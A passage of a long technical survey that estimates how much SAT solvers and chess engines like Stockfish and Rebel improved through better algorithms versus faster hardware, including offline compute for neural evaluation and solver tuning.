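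A rough minimum speedup can be calculated from the paper. While choosing their test set, the researchers ran Glucose on the same 200 formulas, on a machine with a similar clock speed and a higher memory limit. It solved 189 of them in a total of 16,200 seconds (4.5 hours). At most 83 of those runs can have taken 195 seconds or longer, because 84 × 195 is 16,380, so Glucose solved at least 106 formulas in under 195 seconds each. Forklift would have needed more than 900 seconds to reach 106. If the difference between the two modern machines is small, the speedup at that level is therefore at least 4.6, and it could be many times larger.

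Fichte and colleagues published their raw data, so anyone can draw the full curves. Comparing one solver's curves on the two machines would also give a hardware factor. But the curves compare solvers at equal numbers of decided formulas, and the two solvers may have decided different ones. A speedup for each formula would require both running times, and Forklift ran out of time or memory, or otherwise failed, on 95 of the 200 formulas even on the new machine. Koch and colleagues had the same problem with mixed-integer programs.

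Moving from the old machine to the new one evidently helped MapleSat19 much more than Glucose. On the old machine MapleSat19 decides 72 formulas and Glucose 105, but on the new one they decide 187 and 188. This contradicts the assumption that new solvers and new hardware each divide every running time by a constant. Under that assumption, equal counts would mean that the two constants are about equal, so an estimate of the hardware speedup would also give the algorithmic speedup. Later writers needed some assumption of this kind to infer a doubling time of about two years from this paper.

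### Choosing the formulas, the time limit and the memory

Fichte and colleagues needed formulas that were neither trivial for new solvers nor too hard for old ones. They rejected two older collections as too easy, and the full competition sets because many recent instances were too large to run on the old machine. The 200 formulas they chose come from a standard set called set-asp-gauss, whose makers sampled instances of varied difficulty from competitions in 2009 and 2012.

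All four combinations would solve everything in a very easy set, and only new solvers on new hardware would solve anything in a very hard one, so neither could be used to rank the contributions of solvers and hardware. The compromise set leaves out the largest modern formulas, which probably hides some progress of both kinds. It may also favor the newer solvers, since developers have often used it for tuning. Tuning solvers in general sometimes takes a great deal of offline compute.

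The result may also depend on the time limit. Koch and colleagues found a hardware factor of about 20 between a somewhat faster Pentium III and a modern processor. If that roughly holds here, 900 seconds on the old machine correspond to about 45 seconds on the new one, so the experiment in effect compares new solvers given 45 seconds on the new machine with old solvers given 900. With a limit ten times longer, it would compare 450 seconds with 9,000. The outcome would be the same only if the new solvers' advantage did not change with difficulty. If it grows on harder formulas, a longer limit would favor the new solvers.

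The researchers set the memory limit at 512 MB because Intel machines around 2002 rarely had more. Raising it to 1 GB for some solvers made very little difference on these formulas, but the limit would matter a great deal on larger ones. In a later test with a limit of 127 GB, MapleSat19 used up to about 15 GB on a single formula. The time leap therefore reflects the new machine's speed but hardly any of the benefit of its 128 GB of memory.

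Processor caches, the small fast memories next to the cores, also make it harder to separate hardware gains from algorithmic ones. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race but did worst of the new solvers on the Pentium. Fichte and colleagues found no sign that it had run out of memory. They suspect that its data structures and search settings suit modern processors with large caches. The size of this algorithmic improvement depends on the machine, as it does for the linear programming methods that need a GPU.

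### Yearly gains in competition results

Grace estimated a rate of progress from the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. For each industrial or handcrafted formula that appeared in two consecutive competitions, she took the fastest time by any solver in each year and divided the later time by the earlier one. The ratio averaged 0.65 over 189 comparisons, a 19% reduction in solving time per year. For randomly generated formulas, the annual reduction was 12% or 29%, depending on whether she compared the easier or the harder part of each group. Her summary gives a range of 5–15% a year, which is lower than most of her tables suggest.

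These rates look small partly because Grace averaged the ratios of new solving time to old. Suppose one formula takes as long as before and another is solved 100 times faster. The ratios are 1 and 0.01, and their mean is 0.505, which corresponds to a speedup of about 2. The geometric mean, which Koch and colleagues favor, would give a speedup of 10. With Grace's method, if half the formulas take as long as before, the measured speedup can't exceed 2, however much the others improve. She also excluded formulas that no solver could finish in one of the two years being compared, so a formula that became solvable for the first time had no effect on the average.

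Solving times fell faster for harder formulas. Among industrial and handcrafted instances, the annual reduction was 9% for those that took under a second in the first year, 14% for those that took between 1 and 100 seconds, and 24% for those that took longer. Some of this difference may come from unlucky first runs, as with the optimization solvers. The competition also changed its hardware in 2011, although Grace doubts that this explains why progress was so much faster from 2009 to 2011 than in the two years before.

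### Thirty years of solvers on one machine

The two inventors of GRASP, Marques-Silva in 2019 and Sakallah in 2023, said that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades. In response, Biere and colleagues built their "museum" of competition winners and other important solvers going back to 1992. They repaired the code to run correctly on a modern system and tested every solver on the same 2.1 GHz machines, with 5,000 seconds allowed per formula.

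The counts below, for four of the solvers, come from Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*:

| Competition set | Formulas | BerkMin (2003) | MiniSat (2008) | Glucose (2012) | Kissat (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 48 | 67 | 71 | 80 |
| 2011 | 300 | 125 | 193 | 213 | 242 |
| 2019 | 400 | 48 | 178 | 184 | 258 |
| 2020 | 400 | 47 | 112 | 139 | 248 |
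| 2022 | 400 | 77 | 190 | 201 | 276 |
| 2023 | 400 | 62 | 141 | 156 | 220 |

The newer solver, Kissat, decides more formulas than BerkMin on every set, including those of 2022 and 2023, which did not exist when Kissat's developers released the 2020 version. The gap depends on the formulas, with Kissat deciding 1.7 times as many as BerkMin on the 2002 set and 5.4 times as many on the 2019 set.

Biere and colleagues found that yearly progress was mostly slow, with jumps every three to five years. One jump came in 2005 with SatELite, a program that simplifies a formula before the search begins, for example by eliminating variables. On the 2022 set, BerkMin solves 77 formulas, while SatELite combined with MiniSat solves 148. That jump came at the start of the period in dispute. Reaching Kissat's 276 took another 15 years and many separate improvements. The results refute any claim that progress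 stopped, but they refute the claim that there was no breakthrough only if a series of moderate jumps counts as one.

Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they take part in the SAT competition as organizers or contestants and have an interest in showing progress. Contestants also submit many of the formulas. The 2023 winner, a version of CaDiCaL, solved 65 more formulas than Kissat on the 2023 set but 4 fewer on the 2022 set. Biere and colleagues ask whether teams had submitted formulas that suited their own new techniques.

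Like the time leap, the museum reports counts, but its total running times allow the same kind of minimum estimate. In Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, the 2004 version of zChaff decided 113 of 324 formulas from the 2004 competition. Kissat decided 264 in a total of 75,191 seconds, so it must have decided at least 114 of them in under 500 seconds each. zChaff would have needed more than 5,000 seconds to get that far, which makes the speedup at that level at least 10. (The 2003 solver siege did better than zChaff on this set, and measured against siege the minimum is just under 9.)

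A tenfold speedup over 16 years is a reduction in solving time of about 13% a year. This minimum is near the top of Grace's summary range of 5–15% and compatible with the 19% in her table, which would give a speedup of about 29 times over the same period. Both sources therefore show that solvers improved substantially on fixed hardware. Grace's figures describe formulas that solvers could already handle, while the museum's counts also include formulas that became solvable. Both are consistent with the near-draw in the time leap, where the new solvers had to make up for 20 years of faster processors.

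All of these tests give the solver one formula at a time. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) point out in *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT* that in most practical applications, a larger program calls the solver many times on related formulas. According to Biere and colleagues, that study compared the winners of 2016 to 2020 with MiniSat on MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, and found that the newer solvers brought no improvement except on two families of instances. In another application, finding the variables that have the same value in every solution, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin.

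## Chess engines: how much computing an old program needs to match a new one

A chess engine returns a move however little time it has, so comparing two engines avoids a problem with comparing solvers, where the old program may not finish. A researcher can slow the stronger engine down, or give the weaker one more time, until they score equally. The ratio of the computing they then use is the software improvement at that level of play.

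In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed taking one pair of engines and measuring twice how much computing the old one needs to match the new one. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing result.

### Two matches between the same engines

In an old-level match, the old engine runs on a computer of its own time, and the new engine gets less and less computing power until it only just keeps up. In a new-level match, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the old engine gets more and more computing power until it keeps up. In Christiano's invented example, the new engine might need only 1% of the old computer's power at the old level, a gain of 100, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new computer's power at the new level.

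The answers can differ because developers write an engine for the computers they have. An engine from the early 1990s had to play well with very little memory while searching a few thousand positions a second, and nobody could test how it would use a thousand times more. A modern engine keeps a large table of positions it has already searched and spreads its search over many cores, which helps little on a small machine. The new-level match therefore measures both better software and better adaptation to big computers. The old-level match leaves out the adaptation, but it may understate progress, since few people still try to improve engines for tiny machines. Most published estimates use some machine in between, and their results depend on which one.

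Christiano also wanted to give each engine only as much memory as the old machine had. Memory affects playing strength. In *Useful data*, a page of test results maintained by Stockfish's developers, Stockfish 15.1 lost about 48 Elo when its table of searched positions was cut from 64 MB to 1 MB and each player had a minute plus 0.6 seconds a move. It lost about 94 Elo in games four times as long. Christiano also preferred to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned evaluation if producing them took more computing than the old engine's programmers had available.

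### Stockfish 8 on slower and slower machines

*Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) had already covered much of the comparison at the older level of play. It simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slowed-down copies of it and a series of older engines. (hippke is a username on the forum LessWrong.) Stockfish 8, from 2016, still played at Garry Kasparov's level, about 2,850 Elo, with 68 million instructions per second. A 486 desktop computer from 1994 could run 70 million. In 1997, IBM had needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov.

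In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke revised the estimate using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors, because instruction counts are a poor guide to how fast an engine searches. By the new estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer, whereas the PC engines of the day reached it in about 2006. This reduced Stockfish 8's lead over contemporary programs from about 15 years to 10. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) nevertheless repeats the earlier claim about the 1994 machine.

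The follow-up also gives the full series of measurements. It starts from a rating of 3,302 on CCRL, a list based on games among many different engines. Stockfish 8 earned that rating with 40 moves in 15 minutes on an older Athlon processor, which allowed it about 17.5 million positions per move. Then it played against a copy with half as much time, and so on down:

| Thousand positions per move | Elo | Elo lost by halving |
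|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3,302 | |
| 8,738 | 3,288 | 14 |
| 4,369 | 3,268 | 20 |
| 2,185 | 3,240 | 28 |
| 1,092 | 3,205 | 35 |
| 546 | 3,097 | 108 |
| 273 | 3,030 | 67 |
| 137 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 68 | 2,802 | 175 |
| 34 | 2,716 | 86 |
| 17 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 8.5 | 2,238 | 201 |
| 4.3 | 1,903 | 335 |

The results for individual halvings of computing are noisy. The test with the most computing used 100 games, and even if four-fifths of those were draws, the standard error would be about 15 Elo, as large as the measured difference. But the overall pattern is far too strong to be noise. The first four halvings lowered the rating by 97 Elo in total, and the last four lowered it by 899.

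Christiano wondered whether such strongly diminishing returns are a feature of chess or of Stockfish. An engine tuned mostly for a certain amount of computing will play less well than it could at other amounts. hippke replied that most tests during development use very fast games, with a few million positions per move, while major tournaments allow many more. Probably nobody tunes the engine for fewer than a few million. Another engine, Houdini 3, kept gaining at least 70 Elo per doubling of computing up to about 4 million positions per move, whereas Stockfish 8's gains fell below that at about 1 million. The shape of the curve therefore depends at least partly on the engine.

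### Eight years of Stockfish

Christiano planned to award $1,000 for the earlier work and said its main gap was the performance of old engines on new hardware. A third post, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021), tested this, first by comparing two versions of the same engine, Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021). The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the newer one, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35.

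To measure hardware progress, hippke compared good processors that cost under $1,000 in each year. Stockfish searched 78 million positions a second on the 2021 processor, about 8 times as many as the 10 million on the 2013 one. Over these eight years, better software reduced the computing needed by a factor about four times as large as the speedup from faster processors.

The factor of 8 slightly overstates the hardware's contribution, because it counts positions searched by all cores together, and cores working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. In the developers' tests, running Stockfish on eight threads instead of one gained 179 Elo, while giving a single thread eight times as long gained 218.

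At Christiano's request, hippke also ran the comparison the other way, slowing Stockfish 13 down until it matched Stockfish 3. Stockfish 13 needed 375,000 positions per move to match Stockfish 3 at 10 million, a ratio of 27, which hippke gives as 30. This test had only ten games, so it is weak evidence that the direction makes no difference. The standard error of a ten-game match is around 80 Elo, roughly what an engine gains from doubling its time, so the true ratio could easily be half or twice as large. The test that gave 32 used only fast games, of 30 seconds or less, and hippke assumed without checking that longer games would give the same result.

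### Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13

Adaptation to bigger computers should matter more over a longer period. hippke chose Rebel 6 as the engine from the 1990s because the 1997 version of the better-known Fritz had no interface that modern test software could use. Rebel was one of the strongest programs of its day, and a version of it won the world computer championship in Madrid in 1992.

In a first attempt on equal hardware, the slightly newer Stockfish 14 won all 1,000 games. Such a result shows who is better but not by how much. With a rating difference of D, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

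S = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

and no finite D gives a share of zero.

Slowing down Stockfish (this time version 13) solved the problem. Rebel with 16 million positions per move scored about the same as Stockfish with 20,000, a factor of 800. On hippke's laptop, this was 21 seconds per move for Rebel and 0.026 seconds for Stockfish. Both times correspond to 750,000 positions a second, so the factor is in effect a ratio of thinking times, which is a better measure than a ratio of positions because two engines may do very different amounts of work on each position.

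Later hippke rented a server and ran 1,911 games with equal time for both engines, about 17.5 million positions per move. Rebel won none and drew 18, all as White. It scored 9 points out of 1,911, a difference of about 930 Elo by the formula above. The post gives 941, with an uncertainty of 63. The engines used no opening books to vary their first moves, so some games may have closely resembled others, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

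The factor of 800 comes from slowing the new engine to the old one's level. Christiano also asked how much more computing Rebel would need to match Stockfish 13 at full strength. No one has measured this for two engines so far apart, so it can only be extrapolated. According to hippke, Rebel had a rating of 2,415 on a Pentium 90, a processor from 1994, with 90,000 positions per move. On the modern server, its rating was 2,689. It gained 274 Elo from 194 times the computing, an average of 36 Elo per doubling. At that rate, Rebel would need 26 more doublings, a factor of about 70 million, to gain the other 941 Elo needed to match Stockfish 13.

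But the figure of 90,000 positions looks too low. Judging by the speed hippke gives for a slightly slower Pentium, a Pentium 90 would search that many in 12 seconds. The rating of 2,415 comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association. If its games allowed two hours for 40 moves, a common tournament rate, Rebel had three minutes a move and could search about 1.3 million positions. Each doubling of computing would then have added 74 Elo, and Rebel would need about 7,000 times as much to catch up.

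The old-level match is easier to estimate, since the series for Stockfish 8 reaches 2,415 Elo at about 16,000 positions per move. Under the two assumptions about the Pentium, the factors are:

| Level of play | Rebel at 90,000 positions on the Pentium | Rebel at 1.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel on the Pentium 90 | 6 | 85 |
| Rebel on a modern laptop | 800 | 800 |
| Stockfish 13 on a modern server | 70 million | 7,000 |

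Only the factor of 800 comes from a direct test. The top row compares ratings from two different lists, and it would be somewhat higher with Stockfish 13 in place of Stockfish 8. The bottom row assumes that Rebel would keep gaining at a constant rate, which favors Rebel, since Stockfish 8's gains shrank quickly. Whether Rebel's gains stay constant or shrink, the factor rises steeply with the level of play, as Christiano expected.

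In the amateur test *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament*, Petersen ran Stockfish 12 on actual old hardware, a 45 MHz processor, against the Tasc R30, a dedicated chess computer. Stockfish scored 41.5 points out of 42, with its neural-network evaluation switched on and only 8 MB for its table of positions. Modern software evidently has a large advantage even on a very small machine. Petersen didn't slow Stockfish until the scores were even, so the match doesn't show how much less computing it needs to equal the R30.

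### Converting Elo into computing

Matches at equal strength are rare, and ratings are plentiful. Researchers who want a compute factor therefore often convert one from a rating difference. Erdil and colleagues use this rule for Stockfish:

compute factor = exp(Elo gap / 142.987)

Under this rule, every doubling of computing is worth the same number of points, 142.987 × ln 2, or about 99 Elo. A major contributor to Stockfish recommended the constant. It matches the developers' finding that an engine gains 1.43 Elo from running 1% faster when each player has a minute plus 0.6 seconds a move. (The natural logarithm of 1.01 is almost exactly 0.01, and 1.43 divided by 0.01 is 143.)

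The developers recommend their figure only for speedups of up to about 5%. In games of ten seconds, they also found a larger gain of 2.10 Elo per 1%, which makes the constant 210. Both versions can be checked against the two Stockfish engines from 2013 and 2021, whose factor hippke measured directly:

| Source of the Elo gap | Gap | Factor with 143 | Factor with 210 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
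| CCRL list, many engines | 379 | 14 | 6 | 32 |
| Stockfish versions against each other | 631 | 83 | 20 | 32 |

Depending on the rating list and the constant, the rule gives a factor between 6 and 83 for the same improvement. Erdil and colleagues report that Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024. If that is a continuous growth rate, as their formulas suggest, it compounds to a factor of about 81 over eight years. That is close to the estimate from self-play and well over twice the factor that hippke measured.

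Self-play probably inflates rating gaps because two versions of an engine share most of their code. They evaluate most positions alike, and where they differ, the newer version has often fixed a mistake that the older one still makes, so the improvement decides many of the games. Many other differences can decide a game against an unrelated engine, so the same improvement gains fewer points. A match at equal strength is less affected because there is no rating gap to inflate. Christiano still wanted to check the results against a third engine, in case one of the two happened to play unusually well against the other.

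Even the choice of opening positions changes the gap. Stockfish's developers played version 17 (2024) against version 14 (2021), using both balanced openings and openings that give one side an early advantage. Strong engines draw more often from balanced positions, and draws pull the score toward 50%. The developers also gave the older version extra time, to find out how much it needed for an even score:

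| Time for each player | Gap, unbalanced openings | Gap, balanced openings | Factor by the rule | Extra time for an even score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | 165 | 108 | 3.2 or 2.1 | 6 times |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 per move | 164 | 72 | 3.1 or 1.6 | 16 times |

With unbalanced openings, the gap is about 165 Elo in both rows, but version 14 needs 6 times as long to match version 17 in fast games and 16 times as long in slower ones. The factor of 16 must be an extrapolation, since the published results only go up to 8 times as long, and version 17 still led by 46 Elo there. The factor is still clearly larger in slower games, because 8 times as long was enough to put version 14 ahead in the fast ones. Christiano's argument therefore holds even for two versions of one engine released three years apart.

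The two rows of this table need different constants because doubling an engine's time adds fewer Elo points when it already searches deeply. Such an engine finds a better move less often with the extra time, so it needs more doublings to make up 165 Elo. Extra time also adds less as engines improve. In five-second games run by Stockfish's developers, a 20% time advantage added about 38 Elo for Stockfish 7 and about 25 for Stockfish 15. When they announced version 17, the developers told users to expect analysis at least 6 times faster than with version 14 at about the same quality. That is the factor from the faster games, and users who let the engine search for longer can expect a larger one.

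### The newest versions

Stockfish's developers report that version 18, from January 2026, is up to 46 Elo stronger than version 17 and wins four times as many pairs of games as it loses. Stockfish 19, also from 2026, adds up to 44 Elo more. By the rule, these 90 points correspond to a compute factor of 1.9. If each point takes as much extra time to match as it did between versions 14 and 17, the factor is about 2.7 in fast games and 4.6 in slower ones.

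*PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) gives ratings of 2,747 for the original Stockfish and 3,692 for version 18. The rule converts this gap of 945 Elo into a factor of about 740. That is close to the factor of 800 hippke measured for Rebel and Stockfish 13, whose gap at equal time was almost the same. Stockfish 13 went through nearly ten halvings, from 17.5 million positions per move to 20,000, and lost about 96 Elo at each, which happens to be near the rule's 99. But Rebel gained at most 74 Elo per doubling by the estimates above, so for the new-level match, the rule's estimate would be too low by a factor of at least about ten.

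Some of the developers' newest data count how many positions each version must search to reach a given depth:

| Depth | Stockfish 10 | Stockfish 17 | Stockfish 18 | Version 10 divided by 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27,338 | 3,634 | 4,835 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 4.2 million | 0.63 million | 0.78 million | 6.6 |
| 30 | 134.8 million | 6.3 million | 8.0 million | 21 |

Stockfish 10 needs to search 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49. The newer engine skips more of the moves that look unpromising, and the saving compounds as the search goes deeper. But this ratio doesn't show how much less computing Stockfish 17 needs for the same strength. Skipping moves can make an engine miss something, so two engines that search to the same depth may not play equally well. Stockfish 18, for example, searches 28% more positions than Stockfish 17 to reach depth 30, yet it is the stronger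 engine.

### Shares of Elo and factors of computing

The Rebel match led hippke to conclude that hardware accounts for 23% of the progress since the mid-1990s and algorithms for 77%. The total gain, from Rebel on a Pentium 90 to Stockfish 13 on a modern computer, is 1,215 Elo. Moving Rebel to the modern computer adds 274 of these points, and replacing Rebel with Stockfish adds the other 941. The match result is uncertain by 63 points, and this alone means the hardware share could be anywhere from 17% to 28%.

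This percentage is a share of the points, so it does not mean that software improved three times as much as hardware. By hippke's figures, hardware became about 200 times faster, while the new software needed 800 times less computing to play at Rebel's level. Hardware's share is small because Rebel gained so few points from the extra speed.

As with linear programming on GPUs, hardware's share depends on which change comes first. The published results don't include a rating for Stockfish 13 on a Pentium 90. If that rating were 3,000, moving the engine to the modern computer would add 630 points, and hardware would account for 52% of the total gain. If it were 3,300, hardware would account for 27%. In the discussion with Christiano, hippke proposed testing all four combinations of old and new engines and computers, much as Fichte and colleagues did with SAT solvers.

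Hardware's share of the progress between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 depends on how it is measured. Running Stockfish 3 on hardware eight times faster closed 189 Elo of the gap, which is 50% of the 379 points on the CCRL list and 30% of the 631 from self-play. Measured in doublings of computing, hardware contributed three (a factor of 8) and software five (a factor of 32), so the hardware share is 37.5%. The factor of 32 does not depend on a rating list. The 50% share is the least convincing. It implies that the first three of the five doublings needed to close the gap gained 63 Elo each and the last two 95 each, although returns should diminish. The 189 and the 379 most likely come from games played under different conditions.

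Thompson and colleagues got a very different percentage. They collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that computing power explains 88% of the variation in performance, which leaves 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. In their data, ten times the computing power is associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling. But the programs with the most computing power were mostly also the newest, with the best algorithms. In a regression on computing power alone, the estimated effect of computing power therefore includes any algorithmic progress that happened at the same time, whereas hippke ran one unchanged program on a faster machine.

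## Learned evaluation and tuned solvers: computing done before the clock starts

In hippke's comparison, Stockfish 3 needs about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. This factor includes only the compute each engine uses during a game, and leaves out what Stockfish 13's developers used beforehand to train its neural network. Solver comparisons likewise leave out any compute used before the timed run to tune a solver's settings or have a language model rewrite its code.

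### Stockfish's neural network

Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts had written and tuned by hand. The developers then adopted NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network". Tang and colleagues trace the design to 2018 programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. An engine evaluates millions of positions a second, so an ordinary network would slow it down far too much. NNUE avoids most of the computation because a single move changes little on the board.

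*Stockfish NNUE*, an article from the Chessprogramming wiki, describes the design. The original network has about 41,000 inputs for each player, one for every combination of the king's square with another piece's type, color and square. At most 30 of them are on at once, since a board has at most 30 pieces besides the kings. Each input has a list of 256 learned weights, and the first layer adds up the lists for the inputs that are on. If a is that sum and a knight moves from f3 to e5, the engine only has to compute

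a′ = a − w(knight on f3) + w(knight on e5)

Updating a player's existing sum takes 512 additions and subtractions, whereas a fresh sum can take 7,680. Only a king move forces a fresh sum for that player. The remaining layers reduce the two players' combined 512 numbers to 32, then 32 again, then a single score. This takes about 17,000 multiplications of small whole numbers, many of which an ordinary processor can do at once. The network has over 10 million weights, but a typical evaluation uses about 0.2% of them.

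Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network gained 93 Elo over the handwritten formula in 60,000 games of ten seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move, and 89 Elo in 40,000 longer games on eight threads. These gains already account for slower search. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the version with the network examined only about half as many positions a second. The same month, the developers went back to the formula for positions where one side had much more material, which made the engine up to 10% faster and added about 20 Elo.

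Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports that the first release with the network was about 130 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11. Stockfish's announcement attributes the gain to both the network and the retuning of the rest of the engine. The developers deleted the handwritten formula in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to a passage from the Stockfish wiki in *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow ie chess interpretation before compression*. That gap probably exaggerates the network's contribution, because the developers had spent the previous three years fitting the search to the network.

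Under the Elo conversion rule, a gain of 93 points corresponds to 1.6 to 1.9 times as much computing, and 250 points to 3.3 to 5.7 times as much, depending on the constant. Stockfish 13 came out half a year after the switch, so the network probably accounts for a factor of about 2 out of the 32. Most of the gain measured since 2013 would remain without it.

### What it took to make the network

The network learns from positions that an engine has already searched and scored, and it learns to estimate those scores without searching. The first networks learned from millions of positions. For Stockfish 14, in 2021, the developers combined billions of positions scored by Stockfish with billions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself.

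Training on these positions takes little compute. The developers' GPU program produces a good network in a couple of hours, and nnue-pytorch's *Hardware requirements* (2022) recommends a single consumer graphics card, the RTX 2080. At roughly 10 trillion operations a second, a two-hour run can perform about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. Training a language model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes over a thousand times as many.

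Scoring the positions probably took more computing than training on them. Stockfish's announcements give no figure, but if the engine spent 5 milliseconds on each of two billion positions, scoring them would have taken one processor core 116 days. Leela's scores also depend on Leela's training. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) explains that generating self-play games takes by far the most computing in that training, because each position typically requires hundreds of runs of the network. The amount of offline computing behind Stockfish 14 therefore depends on whether one counts Leela's training.

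Testing uses still more computing. Monroe and colleagues note that the Stockfish project continually employs thousands of CPU cores to test over 10,000 proposed changes a year. If games last 60 moves, the 60,000 games behind the 93-point result took about 22 core-days, and the 40,000 games on eight threads took about 237. Even 2,000 cores running all year would supply far more than the 116 core-days assumed for scoring positions. However, estimates of training compute normally cover one successful training run and leave out the experiments before it. A comparison with such an estimate should also leave out Stockfish's test games, or add the language-model developer's experiments.

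Endgame tables are an older form of offline compute. A program works backward from checkmate to find the result of every position with, for example, up to six pieces, and the engine then looks up the result. Dann Corbit, in the forum thread *Elo difference for a 5 or 6-men syzygy*, gives a common estimate of their value, 50 Elo, but he was writing about five-piece tables and gave no data. Stockfish's tests show much smaller gains. *Stockfish github has nice syzygy test* (Jouni, 2020) summarizes tests from before NNUE, in which 149 GB of six-piece tables added about 20 Elo in fast games and 10 in slower ones. The Chessprogramming wiki gives a gain of 2.7 Elo for Stockfish 15. For version 17.1, a test of 50,000 games in *From SF wiki* found a gain of 1.3 Elo, within the margin of error.

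A stronger engine seldom needs the tables, though they are no worse than before. The neural network may now provide much of the benefit they once did, so adding up the Elo gains from each kind of offline work could count some of the same improvement twice.

### Chess without search

Stockfish still searches while it plays. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried to move all of the search into training. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games played on the website Lichess, and Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days, or about 24 years.

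The researchers then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the scores. The largest has 270 million parameters. It estimates a score for each legal move and plays the one with the highest, without looking at any replies. In blitz games on Lichess it reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign in lost positions where a program would play on, that the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and that programs punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

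The model did get some help from search. When its five best moves all had an estimated winning chance above 99%, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among them. Without this step, the model tended to switch between winning plans and sometimes failed to finish the game.

Training took 10 million steps of 4,096 examples, each 79 tokens long. By the approximation C = 6ND, that is about 5 × 10²¹ operations. Even if Stockfish's processor did 100 billion operations a second, the 8,864 days of labeling would come to less than 2% of the training compute. For NNUE, labeling probably takes most of the compute, because the network is tiny.

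The transformer's large offline computation did not reduce the compute it needed at runtime. Monroe and colleagues estimate that the model needs 427 billion operations per move. Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds to score every move in a typical position, which would be 150 billion operations at the same generous processor speed. Stockfish, the transformer's teacher, also plays better. Its rating against other programs was 2,713 when it scored each move separately for 50 milliseconds, and 2,940 when it had 1.5 seconds to search the position as a whole. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to find out how well a network could approximate search, and they call their models "impractical in terms of speed".

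Later work on Leela made play without search much cheaper. Chessformer, the transformer that Monroe and colleagues designed, treats the 64 squares of the board as its tokens. It also learns how strongly each square should draw on information from every other square, given the position. For a rook, for example, the squares that a rook could reach may get more weight. The researchers compared versions that run the network once to pick a move with versions that run it on the position after each legal move:

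| Network | Runs per move | Elo | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 270 million parameters | About 20 | 2,299 | 427 billion |
| Leela, older convolutional network | 1 | 2,096 | 12.5 billion |
| Leela, older convolutional network | About 20 | 2,168 | 249 billion |
| Leela, Chessformer | 1 | 2,374 | 7.6 billion |
| Leela, Chessformer | About 20 | 2,466 | 152 billion |

With one run per move, Chessformer was 75 Elo stronger than DeepMind's model and used 56 times less computing. The improvement can't all be attributed to its design, because it also learned from different data. The researchers avoided the step that needs the most computing, generating self-play games, by reusing games from a 2024 training run of Leela, in which an earlier transformer had searched 600 positions for each move. An estimate that counts only Chessformer's own training omits the computing used to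 produce those games.

A smaller experiment tested one part of the design, the learned weighting of squares. A network of 2.5 million parameters with it played as well, within the margin of error, as a network of 3.7 million parameters with a simpler method of representing position. Both trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size, but the smaller one needed 131 million operations per run instead of 210 million. This change therefore produced a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.6 and cut runtime compute by the same factor.

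In the full engine, which uses search, Chessformer added 105 to 112 Elo over the older network in three matches of 2,000 games. Both versions had equal time on the same GPUs. Leela also beat Stockfish in the final of a knockout tournament, TCEC Cup 11, and won two other events that Stockfish also entered. These wins are weaker evidence of algorithmic progress because Stockfish runs only on CPUs, while Leela normally uses GPUs.

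### Tuning a solver before the timed run

A SAT solver has many settings, such as how often it restarts its search and how many learned clauses it keeps. The best values depend on the formulas. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (2015) describes a competition that tuned solvers before timing them. An automatic procedure had a fixed amount of time to look for good settings for each solver on each type of formula.

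In many cases the tuned settings were much better than the defaults, and for several combinations of solver and formula type the average speedup was several orders of magnitude. Some solvers gained more than others, so tuning often changed the ranking substantially. Using default settings, as Koch and colleagues did for optimization solvers, can therefore change a comparison considerably, at least for SAT. The offline computing time is also easy to account for, because under the rules every solver gets the same tuning procedure and the same time.

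### Solvers written by language models

Tuning adjusts settings that a programmer has provided, but a language model can rewrite the solver's code. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes several systems, including AutoSAT and SolSearch, that do this in a loop. The model proposes a change, the system compiles the new solver and times it on sample formulas, and the results guide the next proposal.

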